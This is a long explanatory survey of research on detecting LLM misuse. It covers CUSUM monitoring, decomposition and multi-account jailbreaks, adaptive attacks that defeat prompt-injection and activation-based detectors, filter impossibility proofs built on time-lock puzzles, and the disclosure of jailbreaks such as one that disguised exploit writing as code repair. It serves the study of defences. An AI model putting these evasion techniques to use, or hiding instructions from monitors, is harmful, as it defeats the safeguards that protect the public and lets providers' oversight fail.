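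This calculation assumes that every harmless user has the same chance of being flagged, which is not true. The classifier might flag 1% of a biology student's questions because they mention pathogens and toxins. Over 1,000 queries, the student would average ten flags and have a 54% chance of reaching the limit of ten. If a service had 100,000 accounts of this size and 100 belonged to such students, about 54 of those students would reach the limit. If five attackers also reached it, they would make up only about 8% of the accounts that did.

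A monitor could compare students with other students, or an account with its own past. Both methods need more information about the user and can make mistakes when someone changes jobs or starts a new course. A monitor can also examine what the flagged exchanges have in common. Twenty versions of one refused request are more suspicious than twenty flagged exchanges on different textbook topics.

The count also fails when an attacker uses several accounts. Fifty flags would stand out on one account, but not if the attacker spread them evenly across 50, because about 39% of ordinary 1,000-query accounts would have at least one flag. To count the flags together, the monitor would first have to link the accounts, for example through similar prompts or shared payment details.

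### Deciding when to act

A fixed limit of ten flags does not account for when the flags occur. Three flags in 20 queries are much stronger evidence of an attack than three in 20,000. A sequential test accounts for this by updating the evidence after every query and stopping once there is enough to decide.

One such test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each query $i$, the monitor calculates a log-likelihood ratio $\ell_i$, which is positive if the result is more likely from an attacker than from an ordinary user. It adds this to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

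$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

and raises an alarm when $G_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. The floor at zero prevents a long harmless history from cancelling out later evidence of an attack.

In the earlier example, the classifier flags 5% of an attacker's queries and 0.05% of an ordinary user's. A flag therefore adds $\ln(0.05/0.0005) \approx 4.6$ to the total, and an unflagged query subtracts about 0.05. The table gives approximate results for two thresholds.

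| Threshold $h$ | Average queries before an attacker triggers an alarm | Ordinary queries per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 160,000 |
| 12 | 70 | 10 million |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms about 60 times rarer but lets the attacker send about 25 more queries. This is worthwhile if the attacker needs thousands of tries, but not if 50 are enough. Like a simple count, the test can also wrongly flag unusual users. Even at the higher threshold, the biology student would trigger an alarm roughly once every thousand queries.

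For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to nearly minimise the worst-case delay in detection. The guarantee holds only if the evidence tends to fall during harmless use and rise during an attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested what happens when an attacker splits a harmful request into four polite messages. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations on six open-weight models, scored each turn for harm and combined the scores with CUSUM. The monitor raised an alarm slightly less often in conversations that ended in a jailbreak (306 of 2,526, or 12.1%) than in those where the attack failed or was absent (523 of 3,474, or 15.1%).

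The 15.1% that Pratap and colleagues call a false positive rate probably includes some correct alarms, because many of those 3,474 conversations were probably failed attacks. Half of the tests used a scorer that only looks for keywords, and the published totals combine its results with those of a scorer that uses a language model. The low detection rate is still a serious problem for this kind of monitor, because adding up evidence cannot help if each message provides almost none. The experiment covered only single conversations, so it does not show how well CUSUM would detect repeated failures on an account.

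An alarm can also come at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In one transcript, the agent agrees to send a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore give a monitor credit only if its first alarm comes between the time the agent first commits to doing harm and the time it completes the harmful task.

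Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95 on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps and 0.99 on prompt injections. Monitors that judged the conversation's content scored only 0.52 on injections, barely better than chance. But all the monitors did poorly on timing when the user had split up the task, so a monitor can be good at finding harmful transcripts afterwards and still be unable to stop the harm. The researchers allowed alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a large service could investigate.

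### When every message looks harmless

A decomposition attack splits a task into harmless pieces. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested one in which a weak model without safeguards breaks up a question, sends the pieces to a stronger model and combines the answers. They used 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, mainly because it refused, and 50.6% through the better of two versions of the attack. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, but the weak model alone did little better than chance.

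The pieces are hard to detect one at a time. In the activations of a small Llama model, most of them were close to ordinary biology questions, whereas conventional jailbreaks were close to the refused ones. Brown and colleagues therefore propose keeping a history for each user and judging the accumulated requests, and they report promising early results. In their tests, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces in one version of the attack, so a monitor could also count refusals.

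A history for each user is of little help if the pieces come from different accounts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. Their system compares each new request with all earlier ones, using two encoders:

1. The researchers train one encoder to place pieces of the same harmful plan close together, even if they have little in common on the surface. Questions about wiring and about fertiliser, for example, might both belong to a plan for a bomb.
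2. They leave the other encoder unchanged. It measures ordinary similarity and acts as a check, so that the system does not treat unrelated people asking about wiring as a group of attackers.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on harmful plans that were not in its training data. It detected more than 76% of them with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Each request needs only one pass through each small encoder, which makes the method practical for a busy service.

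However, if only 100 of 10 million requests came from attackers, fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct at those rates. The system could still be useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely. All the harmful plans in the data came from public test sets, and the researchers split them with one method and three models, so people planning real attacks may divide their questions differently.

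### What providers do with a flag

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes the usual responses in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). A provider can block or change a reply, end the session, send the exchange to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact the police. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than automated systems, but they are slower and have to read private conversations. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, authorised employees review flagged content when the classifier's confidence is too low.

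Providers also search their logs for patterns that the live classifiers missed. They can use slower and more expensive methods for this because no user is waiting for a reply, but by then the attacker may already have the answer.

Closing an account is useful only to the extent that a new one is hard to get, so Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attack requires, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests identity checks for people who receive access to models with fewer safeguards. An attacker who is banned immediately can tell which query caused the ban, so Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries. With a language model, one of those extra queries could succeed.

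Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse they have found. Brown and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which OpenAI described people who used language models at every stage of fraudulent job applications. The users asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which are common and legitimate requests. OpenAI could see the fraud only by looking at many sequences of requests together.

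Anthropic reported in 2026 that attackers had used many accounts in different locations for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's replies. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from the available reports that batch-level defences probably detect such attacks only in hindsight. It calls real-time detection an important open problem, because the provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can see the pattern. A jailbreak spread over several accounts would be hard to detect for the same reason.

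A monitor may have little evidence to work with. In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people ask about the last two for harmless reasons, and a monitor would have had to connect a handful of questions rather than hundreds of failed attempts.

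Published cases include only misuse that someone found and chose to report, so they cannot show what share of attackers a provider's monitoring catches.

### Repair after detection

Finding an attack also lets the provider block similar ones. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a method for this called Rapid Response. The provider collects a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variations, and uses these to update its defences against the whole family of attacks, for instance by training an input classifier.

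Rapid Response assumes that some attacks will succeed at first and aims to shorten how long they work. It therefore depends on the provider noticing the first few examples, and it offers little protection if a single success could cause serious harm. The fix can also affect honest users, as Anthropic's fix for the Amazon researchers' technique did.

Outsiders find some jailbreaks before monitoring does, and bug bounties pay them for their reports. But Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that many researchers have no safe way to report jailbreaks. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for doing so. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and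 sign a non-disclosure agreement.

These agreements have a reasonable purpose, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to how much the agreements restrict. Anthropic's terms require its consent to publish even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher could warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Each developer grades the reports itself, often by unpublished criteria, and has a reason to call a finding minor.

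Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding on a date agreed with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the model's suspension.

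Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have programmes for reporting security flaws, they exclude jailbreaks. Google says this is because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, as Rapid Response aims to do. Both may be partly right, because a new filter can be quick to train but leave the weakness in the underlying model.

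When they tried Google's tools, they could mark a reply as unsafe but couldn't explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI asks people to report model behaviour by email. Barton-Cooper sent a report about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response.

They suggest that developers may also fear legal liability, since a record of a known danger could help someone sue for negligence. This motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it led any company to ignore a report. Their account of the channels is stronger because it rests mostly on the companies' published terms. Both men find jailbreaks, so they have a professional interest in the matter but also first-hand experience of reporting them.

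They want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to grade each report, notify every affected company and set a deadline for publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

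### The privacy cost of keeping records

Monitoring over time requires a provider to keep records of what people ask, including medical worries and business secrets. Staff could misuse these records, thieves could steal them and courts could demand them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that extensive logging raises serious privacy concerns and suggests that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for customers who handle classified information.

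Deleting records sooner reduces privacy risks but makes slow attacks harder to detect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so an account flagged once a week would have only about four flags on record. Keeping records longer would reveal more of the pattern, but it would also increase the privacy risk to everyone else whose conversations the provider keeps.

A provider can reduce the cost by storing less about each exchange. Chen and colleagues' detector keeps 256 numbers per image instead of the image. They estimated that 100 hours of queries from the heaviest user would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most $0.14 a month to store. The numbers are not anonymous, though, because anyone with the encoder could check whether a user had sent a particular picture.

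To count flags, a provider needs to store even less. It could keep only a total for each account and the text of flagged exchanges, which at a flag rate of 0.05% would be about 5,000 out of 10 million. This would be enough to catch many attackers whom a classifier flags repeatedly, but not decomposition attacks, whose pieces may never be flagged. To find those, the provider has to keep some record of ordinary questions from ordinary users. Users therefore lose the most privacy when providers look for the attacks that monitors are currently worst at detecting.

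## How detectors fare against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a detector on attacks written before it existed. A real attacker can try a prompt, see whether it gets through, and revise it until it does. Detectors that catch nearly every old attack often miss the revised ones, and some theorists have argued that no filter can be reliable against an attacker who adapts.

### Why static test sets overstate robustness

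*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues for a harder test of defences. It starts from a rule that security engineers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. A static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks, reverses this order because the attacks come first.

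Let $S(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$. If $A$ is the set of all attacks that someone could make and $T$ is the test set, then

$$\max_{a \in T} S(a, D) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} S(a, D)$$

A static test measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds, but a determined attacker can keep looking for others that work better. A high success rate on the test set therefore shows that a defence is weak, while a low one shows only that it stops those particular attacks. The gap between the measured rate and what such an attacker could achieve is likely to be wider if the developer trained the defence on examples similar to those in the test.

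A detector's score on held-out examples can be a poor guide to how it will perform against attackers who adapt, because they choose their inputs to fool it. In most machine learning nobody does this, so a program that recognises 95% of the cats in its test photographs will do about as well on new photographs from the same source. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and an attacker can draw new ones at random, the attacker needs about 20 tries on average to find one that it misses, and fewer after learning what the missed attacks have in common.

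An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to beat it, gives a closer estimate of how often the strongest possible attack would succeed, but may still underestimate it. Nasr and colleagues hold that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

Detectors for image classifiers had already proved vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Researchers had proposed many ways to detect images altered to fool a classifier, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them. Nasr and colleagues cite that work as evidence that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. They also cite a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, one of several papers in which variants of known, simple attacks broke defences published at leading conferences.

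A gradient-based program usually finds an attack on an image defence with little computation if one exists, but automated searches against language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, typically takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find one 20-token suffix. If GCG is run unchanged against a new defence and fails, a researcher may conclude that the defence is strong when the attack was merely poorly suited to it. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were ten years ago.

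### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

To show how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. They used four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient-based search
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks
- a search in which a language model repeatedly revises the best earlier attempts
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes

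In one study, researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences tested. The developers of most of the defences tested had originally reported rates near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for assistants that use tools, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search succeeded less often with GPT-5 Mini: 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% with no defence. RPO, which adds automatically optimised text to discourage harmful replies, failed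 to stop 98% of the attacks by the trained attacker and 96% of those from the gradient search.

Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request it tried against circuit breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in image research, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Training that generated new attacks as it went along helped, but only against the types it generated.

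The remaining six are all prompt injection detectors. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions. The table shows how well these five did at protecting an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo. The number of tries is the median for the searches that succeeded, and the last column gives the share of the user's own tasks that the assistant completed.

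| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Tries needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped few of the fixed attacks, so adaptation explains only part of their failure. MELON and PIGuard show the effect of adaptation more clearly, since both stopped every fixed attack but failed against most adapted ones. PIGuard did best against adapted attacks, but the assistant completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone adjusted it to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

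The results for GPT-5 Mini show even more clearly how a static test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a detector, so a developer who added a useless detector and ran only that test could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

The sixth detector, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret phrase to repeat and flags the input as an attack if the model fails to repeat it. The trained attacker learned to pass this check while making the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the assigned one. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

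Knowing a detector's design helps attackers to varying degrees. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with a full description. Against the classifiers, the search also used the detector's confidence score after every try, which a commercial service would probably not reveal. The competition's participants did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, but still produced hundreds of successful attacks on detectors.

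The competition shows that a large group of people will probably find a way through, but not how often a typical attacker would. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. But the search had only one run at each scenario, while up to several hundred people worked separately. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. On GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector, the share that worked rounded to 0.0%, and it was no higher without the detector.

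Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the requests, models and attacks differ. PIGuard's 71% and the 100% for circuit breakers therefore do not show that detectors work better than training. Even the five detectors in the table, which faced similar tasks, operate at different levels of strictness.

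The 12 defences are also not a representative sample. The researchers left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injected instruction cannot change an existing plan. This design would have stopped most of the attacks in the test, but it suits only a limited range of tasks. The study also left out the much larger classifiers that guard Claude and ChatGPT against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as one part of a defence, since detectors are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

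### Jailbreak detectors that read activations and gradients

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors that use the model's internal state. They assumed an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector, who used a version of GCG to search for suffixes that would get an answer and also make the detector less likely to flag the prompt. They tailored the attack to each detector and gave each detector a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught, first with ordinary GCG suffixes and then with adapted ones.

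| Detector | Ordinary, Llama 2 7B | Adapted, Llama 2 7B | Adapted, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

Every detector except MTK, which Zhang and colleagues designed, failed completely on Vicuna. On Llama 2, HiddenDetect, SaP and GradSafe also failed almost completely, while HSF lost much less but had been poor to begin with. All four calculate a score from activations or gradients. An attacker can calculate the same score and use a search to lower it step by step. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves many ways to evade the detector and still get a harmful answer.

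The same detectors also raise false alarms on harmless prompts that contain sensitive words. The adaptive attack did not cause these false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues measured in a separate experiment. In the adaptive test, false positive rates stayed between 3% and 9%. Together, the two experiments show that moving the threshold is not a solution. A lower threshold might catch some adapted attacks, but it would block even more questions from people such as nurses and shopkeepers worried about theft.

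MTK works differently. Its developer collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts as reference points, and a new prompt goes through these steps:

1. At each layer of the model, MTK ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten closest harmless prompts and averages their ranks. The average is low if the new prompt sits among harmless ones.
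3. It lists these averages from the first layer to the last, which gives the prompt's "trajectory" through the model.
4. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on the trajectories of harmless prompts, flags the prompt if its trajectory is unusual.

The idea is that a jailbreak contains a harmful request but only works if the model treats it as harmless. Its activations should therefore be close to those of harmful prompts at some layers and move towards those of harmless prompts at later ones, while an ordinary question's activations should stay close to those of harmless prompts at every layer.

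Zhang and colleagues also report how often an attack both works and escapes detection, which they calculate as

$$\mathrm{eASR} = \mathrm{ASR} \times (1 - \mathrm{TPR})$$

For MTK on Llama 2, this gives $0.72 \times 0.24 \approx 17\%$, compared with 48% to 78% for the other four detectors. The formula assumes that whether a prompt works is independent of whether the detector catches it. If every prompt that evaded the detector also worked, the true figure would be 24%, and if none did, it would be zero.

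A better reason to be cautious about MTK is that it may look robust only because it makes gradients hard to use. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker cannot calculate a gradient through them, and Zhang and colleagues had to aim their search at a smoother substitute. They treat this as a strength, but in image research, defences of this kind often looked robust until someone attacked them another way. Two of the attackers used by Nasr and colleagues, the trained model and the search by revision, need no gradients, and nobody appears to have published a test of MTK against either.

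The evidence may also be weaker than it appears. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes at nine settings each on Llama 2, and the estimated rate of undetected success never exceeded 19%. But most of the detection rates in that set of results are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each setting used only about 21 attack prompts. If so, the 76% in the table is 16 out of 21, and the true rate could be roughly 50% to 90%.

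Tehabsim and colleagues have tested MTK independently, but only on published attacks that nobody had adapted to it. On Llama 3 8B, it missed most of them once the allowed false positive rate fell from 5% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in their own tests, where MTK caught 93% of ordinary GCG suffixes at a 5% false positive rate and 19% at 0.1%. A busy service would need a rate at least that low, so MTK would miss most attacks on it even if no attacker adapted.

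### Deployed classifiers and the case for raising costs

The classifiers that protect leading commercial models have had much more investment than these research prototypes. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reports that an automated attack beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries, at a cost of about $210. The attack's only feedback was whether the system blocked each input.

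Those prices leave out most of a real attacker's expenses. The test accounts were exempt from bans, and AISI says repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed. If one query in ten raised a flag and the provider closed an account after 100 flags, an attack of 660,000 queries would use up about 660 accounts, and getting them could easily cost more than the queries. The method also took AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop people with less skill and smaller budgets. Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

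There is also evidence that attacking some systems now takes experts longer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to prohibited biology questions. The first system took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

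The testers still broke both systems, as they have every system they have tested. Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed to break the latest models from different companies ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. He attributed the gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and not to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

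Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The 40-fold increase compares just two systems, and how long one team takes to find one jailbreak depends heavily on luck. The testers also gain experience, so a jailbreak that takes a given number of hours now may be harder to find than one that took as long two years ago. The spread in FAR.AI's 2026 cost estimates suggests that the wide differences between developers have continued.

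Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a day's use of rented computers can defeat it. That is a sensible rule for claims about security, because readers will assume that a "robust" defence would stop a determined attacker. But a detector that fails this test can still be useful to a provider. If most would-be attackers give up within an hour, a system that takes experts seven hours to break will stop most of them, though not a skilled and patient group.

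AISI expects dangerous abilities to become cheap and widespread eventually, because the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay that point and give governments and companies time to prepare.

One weakness of the argument is that only the first attacker has to put in the full effort. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it in minutes, as AISI's testers did with the weakness they already knew about. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects a system only if the provider also finds and fixes them quickly after they begin to spread. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

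### Whether filters can work in principle

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) try to prove that filtering must fail, however much its developers spend. They offer two arguments, one about programs and one about coded text.

The argument about programs rests on Rice's theorem. If some programs behave in ways a provider permits and others do not, the theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can reliably identify which of those programs would do something prohibited.

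This conclusion depends on three premises. The first is that whether a program is permitted depends on what it does, not on how it is written, which is reasonable for malicious software. The second is that programs can use unlimited memory. Real computers can't, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to them, although checking what a program will do remains very hard in practice. The third is that the filter must give the right answer for every program. A provider could instead use a filter that blocks any program it cannot verify, which would never pass a malicious program. The theorem implies that this filter would also block some harmless programs, but not how many, which is what matters in practice.

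Their other argument holds even for texts of limited length. It has these premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible code $g$ that the user describes, and so can write $g(x)$ in place of $x$.
2. If a text $x$ is prohibited, then $g(x)$ is also prohibited for any user who can decode it.
3. The filter does not know which codes the user can decode.

Suppose the filter permits some texts and prohibits others. For any permitted text $m$ and any prohibited text $y$, some reversible code turns $y$ into $m$, and the user might know that code. By the second premise, the filter should then have prohibited $m$. This holds for every permitted text, so the filter must prohibit either everything or nothing.

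The proof is valid, but it uses a standard that no provider has to meet. Under that standard, a text counts as prohibited if it could possibly be an encoded version of a prohibited text. Even a weather forecast would count, because two people might have agreed that it stands for something else. A practical filter would estimate the probability of such an agreement, which is close to zero for nearly all weather forecasts.

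The proof also allows the code to depend on the two texts. But a user whose codebook matches one particular forecast to one particular set of instructions already has the instructions and learns nothing from the model. To learn something new, the user needs a general code chosen in advance. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this and give encryption as an example. But encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, and a filter could block unreadable replies, though this would also block some legitimate requests for coded text.

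The first premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in such exercises. Models that can run programs come much closer to satisfying it, but Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 showed that disguising an answer can still make it worse. The third premise is weaker when the filter reads the whole exchange, since the user normally has to explain the code to the model. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the explanation could itself be a program, which brings back the difficulty of predicting what a program will do.

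They add that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them, so even a perfect judge of individual replies would not be enough. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring. That advice is sound even if the proofs are less applicable in practice than claimed.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a more precise result. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts. It says that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. In the terms used for detectors, any such filter $F$ has

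$$\Pr[F \text{ flags} \mid \text{harmful prompt}] - \Pr[F \text{ flags} \mid \text{harmless prompt}] \approx 0$$

Its true positive rate is practically the same as its false positive rate, so it does no better than flagging prompts at random.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. In the best-known version, the solver has to compute

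$$x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the product of two large secret primes. The only known method for someone who does not know the primes is to square a number $t$ times, one after another, and extra computers do not help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If $t$ is one billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the setter only a few thousand multiplications. In the proof, the attacker seals a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to open it and the filter does not.

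The table sets out what the theorem needs and how well each premise fits a real product.

| Premise | Fit with real products |
|---|---|
| The filter does much less computing than the model | Often true, because providers want cheap filters, but they can pay for a larger one |
| The filter works from outside and cannot read the model's activations | True of most guard classifiers, but not of probes |
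| Time-lock puzzles exist | Unproven, but a common assumption in cryptography |
| Harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in | True |
| The model solves the puzzle and obeys the message | True of the model constructed for the proof, but not established for any commercial model |

The last premise matters most. Ball and colleagues prove that some model exists for which prompt filters fail, but they admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary model would have to identify the puzzle, carry out a very long exact calculation and then follow the result. If it used a calculator or wrote out its reasoning, the instruction would appear in readable form, where a second filter could check it.

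They defend contrived examples by arguing that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum programs that many had regarded as a curiosity until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. These precedents are a good reason to take the result seriously, but they do not show that current models have the weakness.

The first premise describes a real risk even without cryptography, because a small filter may not be able to interpret everything that a large model can. AISI points out that an attacker and a capable model could converse in a language or an encoding that a weaker monitor cannot follow. The theorem shows that training cannot remove this gap in every case while the filter remains much weaker than the model. The second premise suggests one way to narrow the gap. A probe reads the activations of the model it protects,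 so it can use what the model has already computed. Ball and colleagues' impossibility result covers only filters without such access, and they conclude that safety has to depend partly on what happens inside the model.

Two other versions of the theorem cover more powerful filters, including ones that do as much computing as the model. They require the model to share a secret with the attacker, or to have a key that lets attackers send it messages nobody else can read. Such a model is already working with the attacker, so these versions concern sabotage or deception by the model more than ordinary jailbreaks. Another result, for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, is that if a hidden watermark can survive a given kind of editing, so can a hidden harmful instruction.

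Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read replies. For any model, there could be another whose harmful replies no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's, even if the filter does more computing than the model. They assume that nobody can easily tell from the text whether a reply is harmful. They note that where people can tell, a filter is easy to build. The theorem therefore has little bearing on plain instructions for making a weapon, which a novice must be able to read in order to use. It applies much better to Ball and colleagues' own example, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer.

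## How serious a given jailbreak is

Every detector misses some attacks, so developers and governments have to decide which jailbreaks matter most. They had no agreed way to do this in June 2026, when the US government acted on one report about Claude Fable 5 and the model was out of service for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

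On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive. This was the first known case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

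Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood their concern to be a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they did this by presenting a security test as ordinary code repair.

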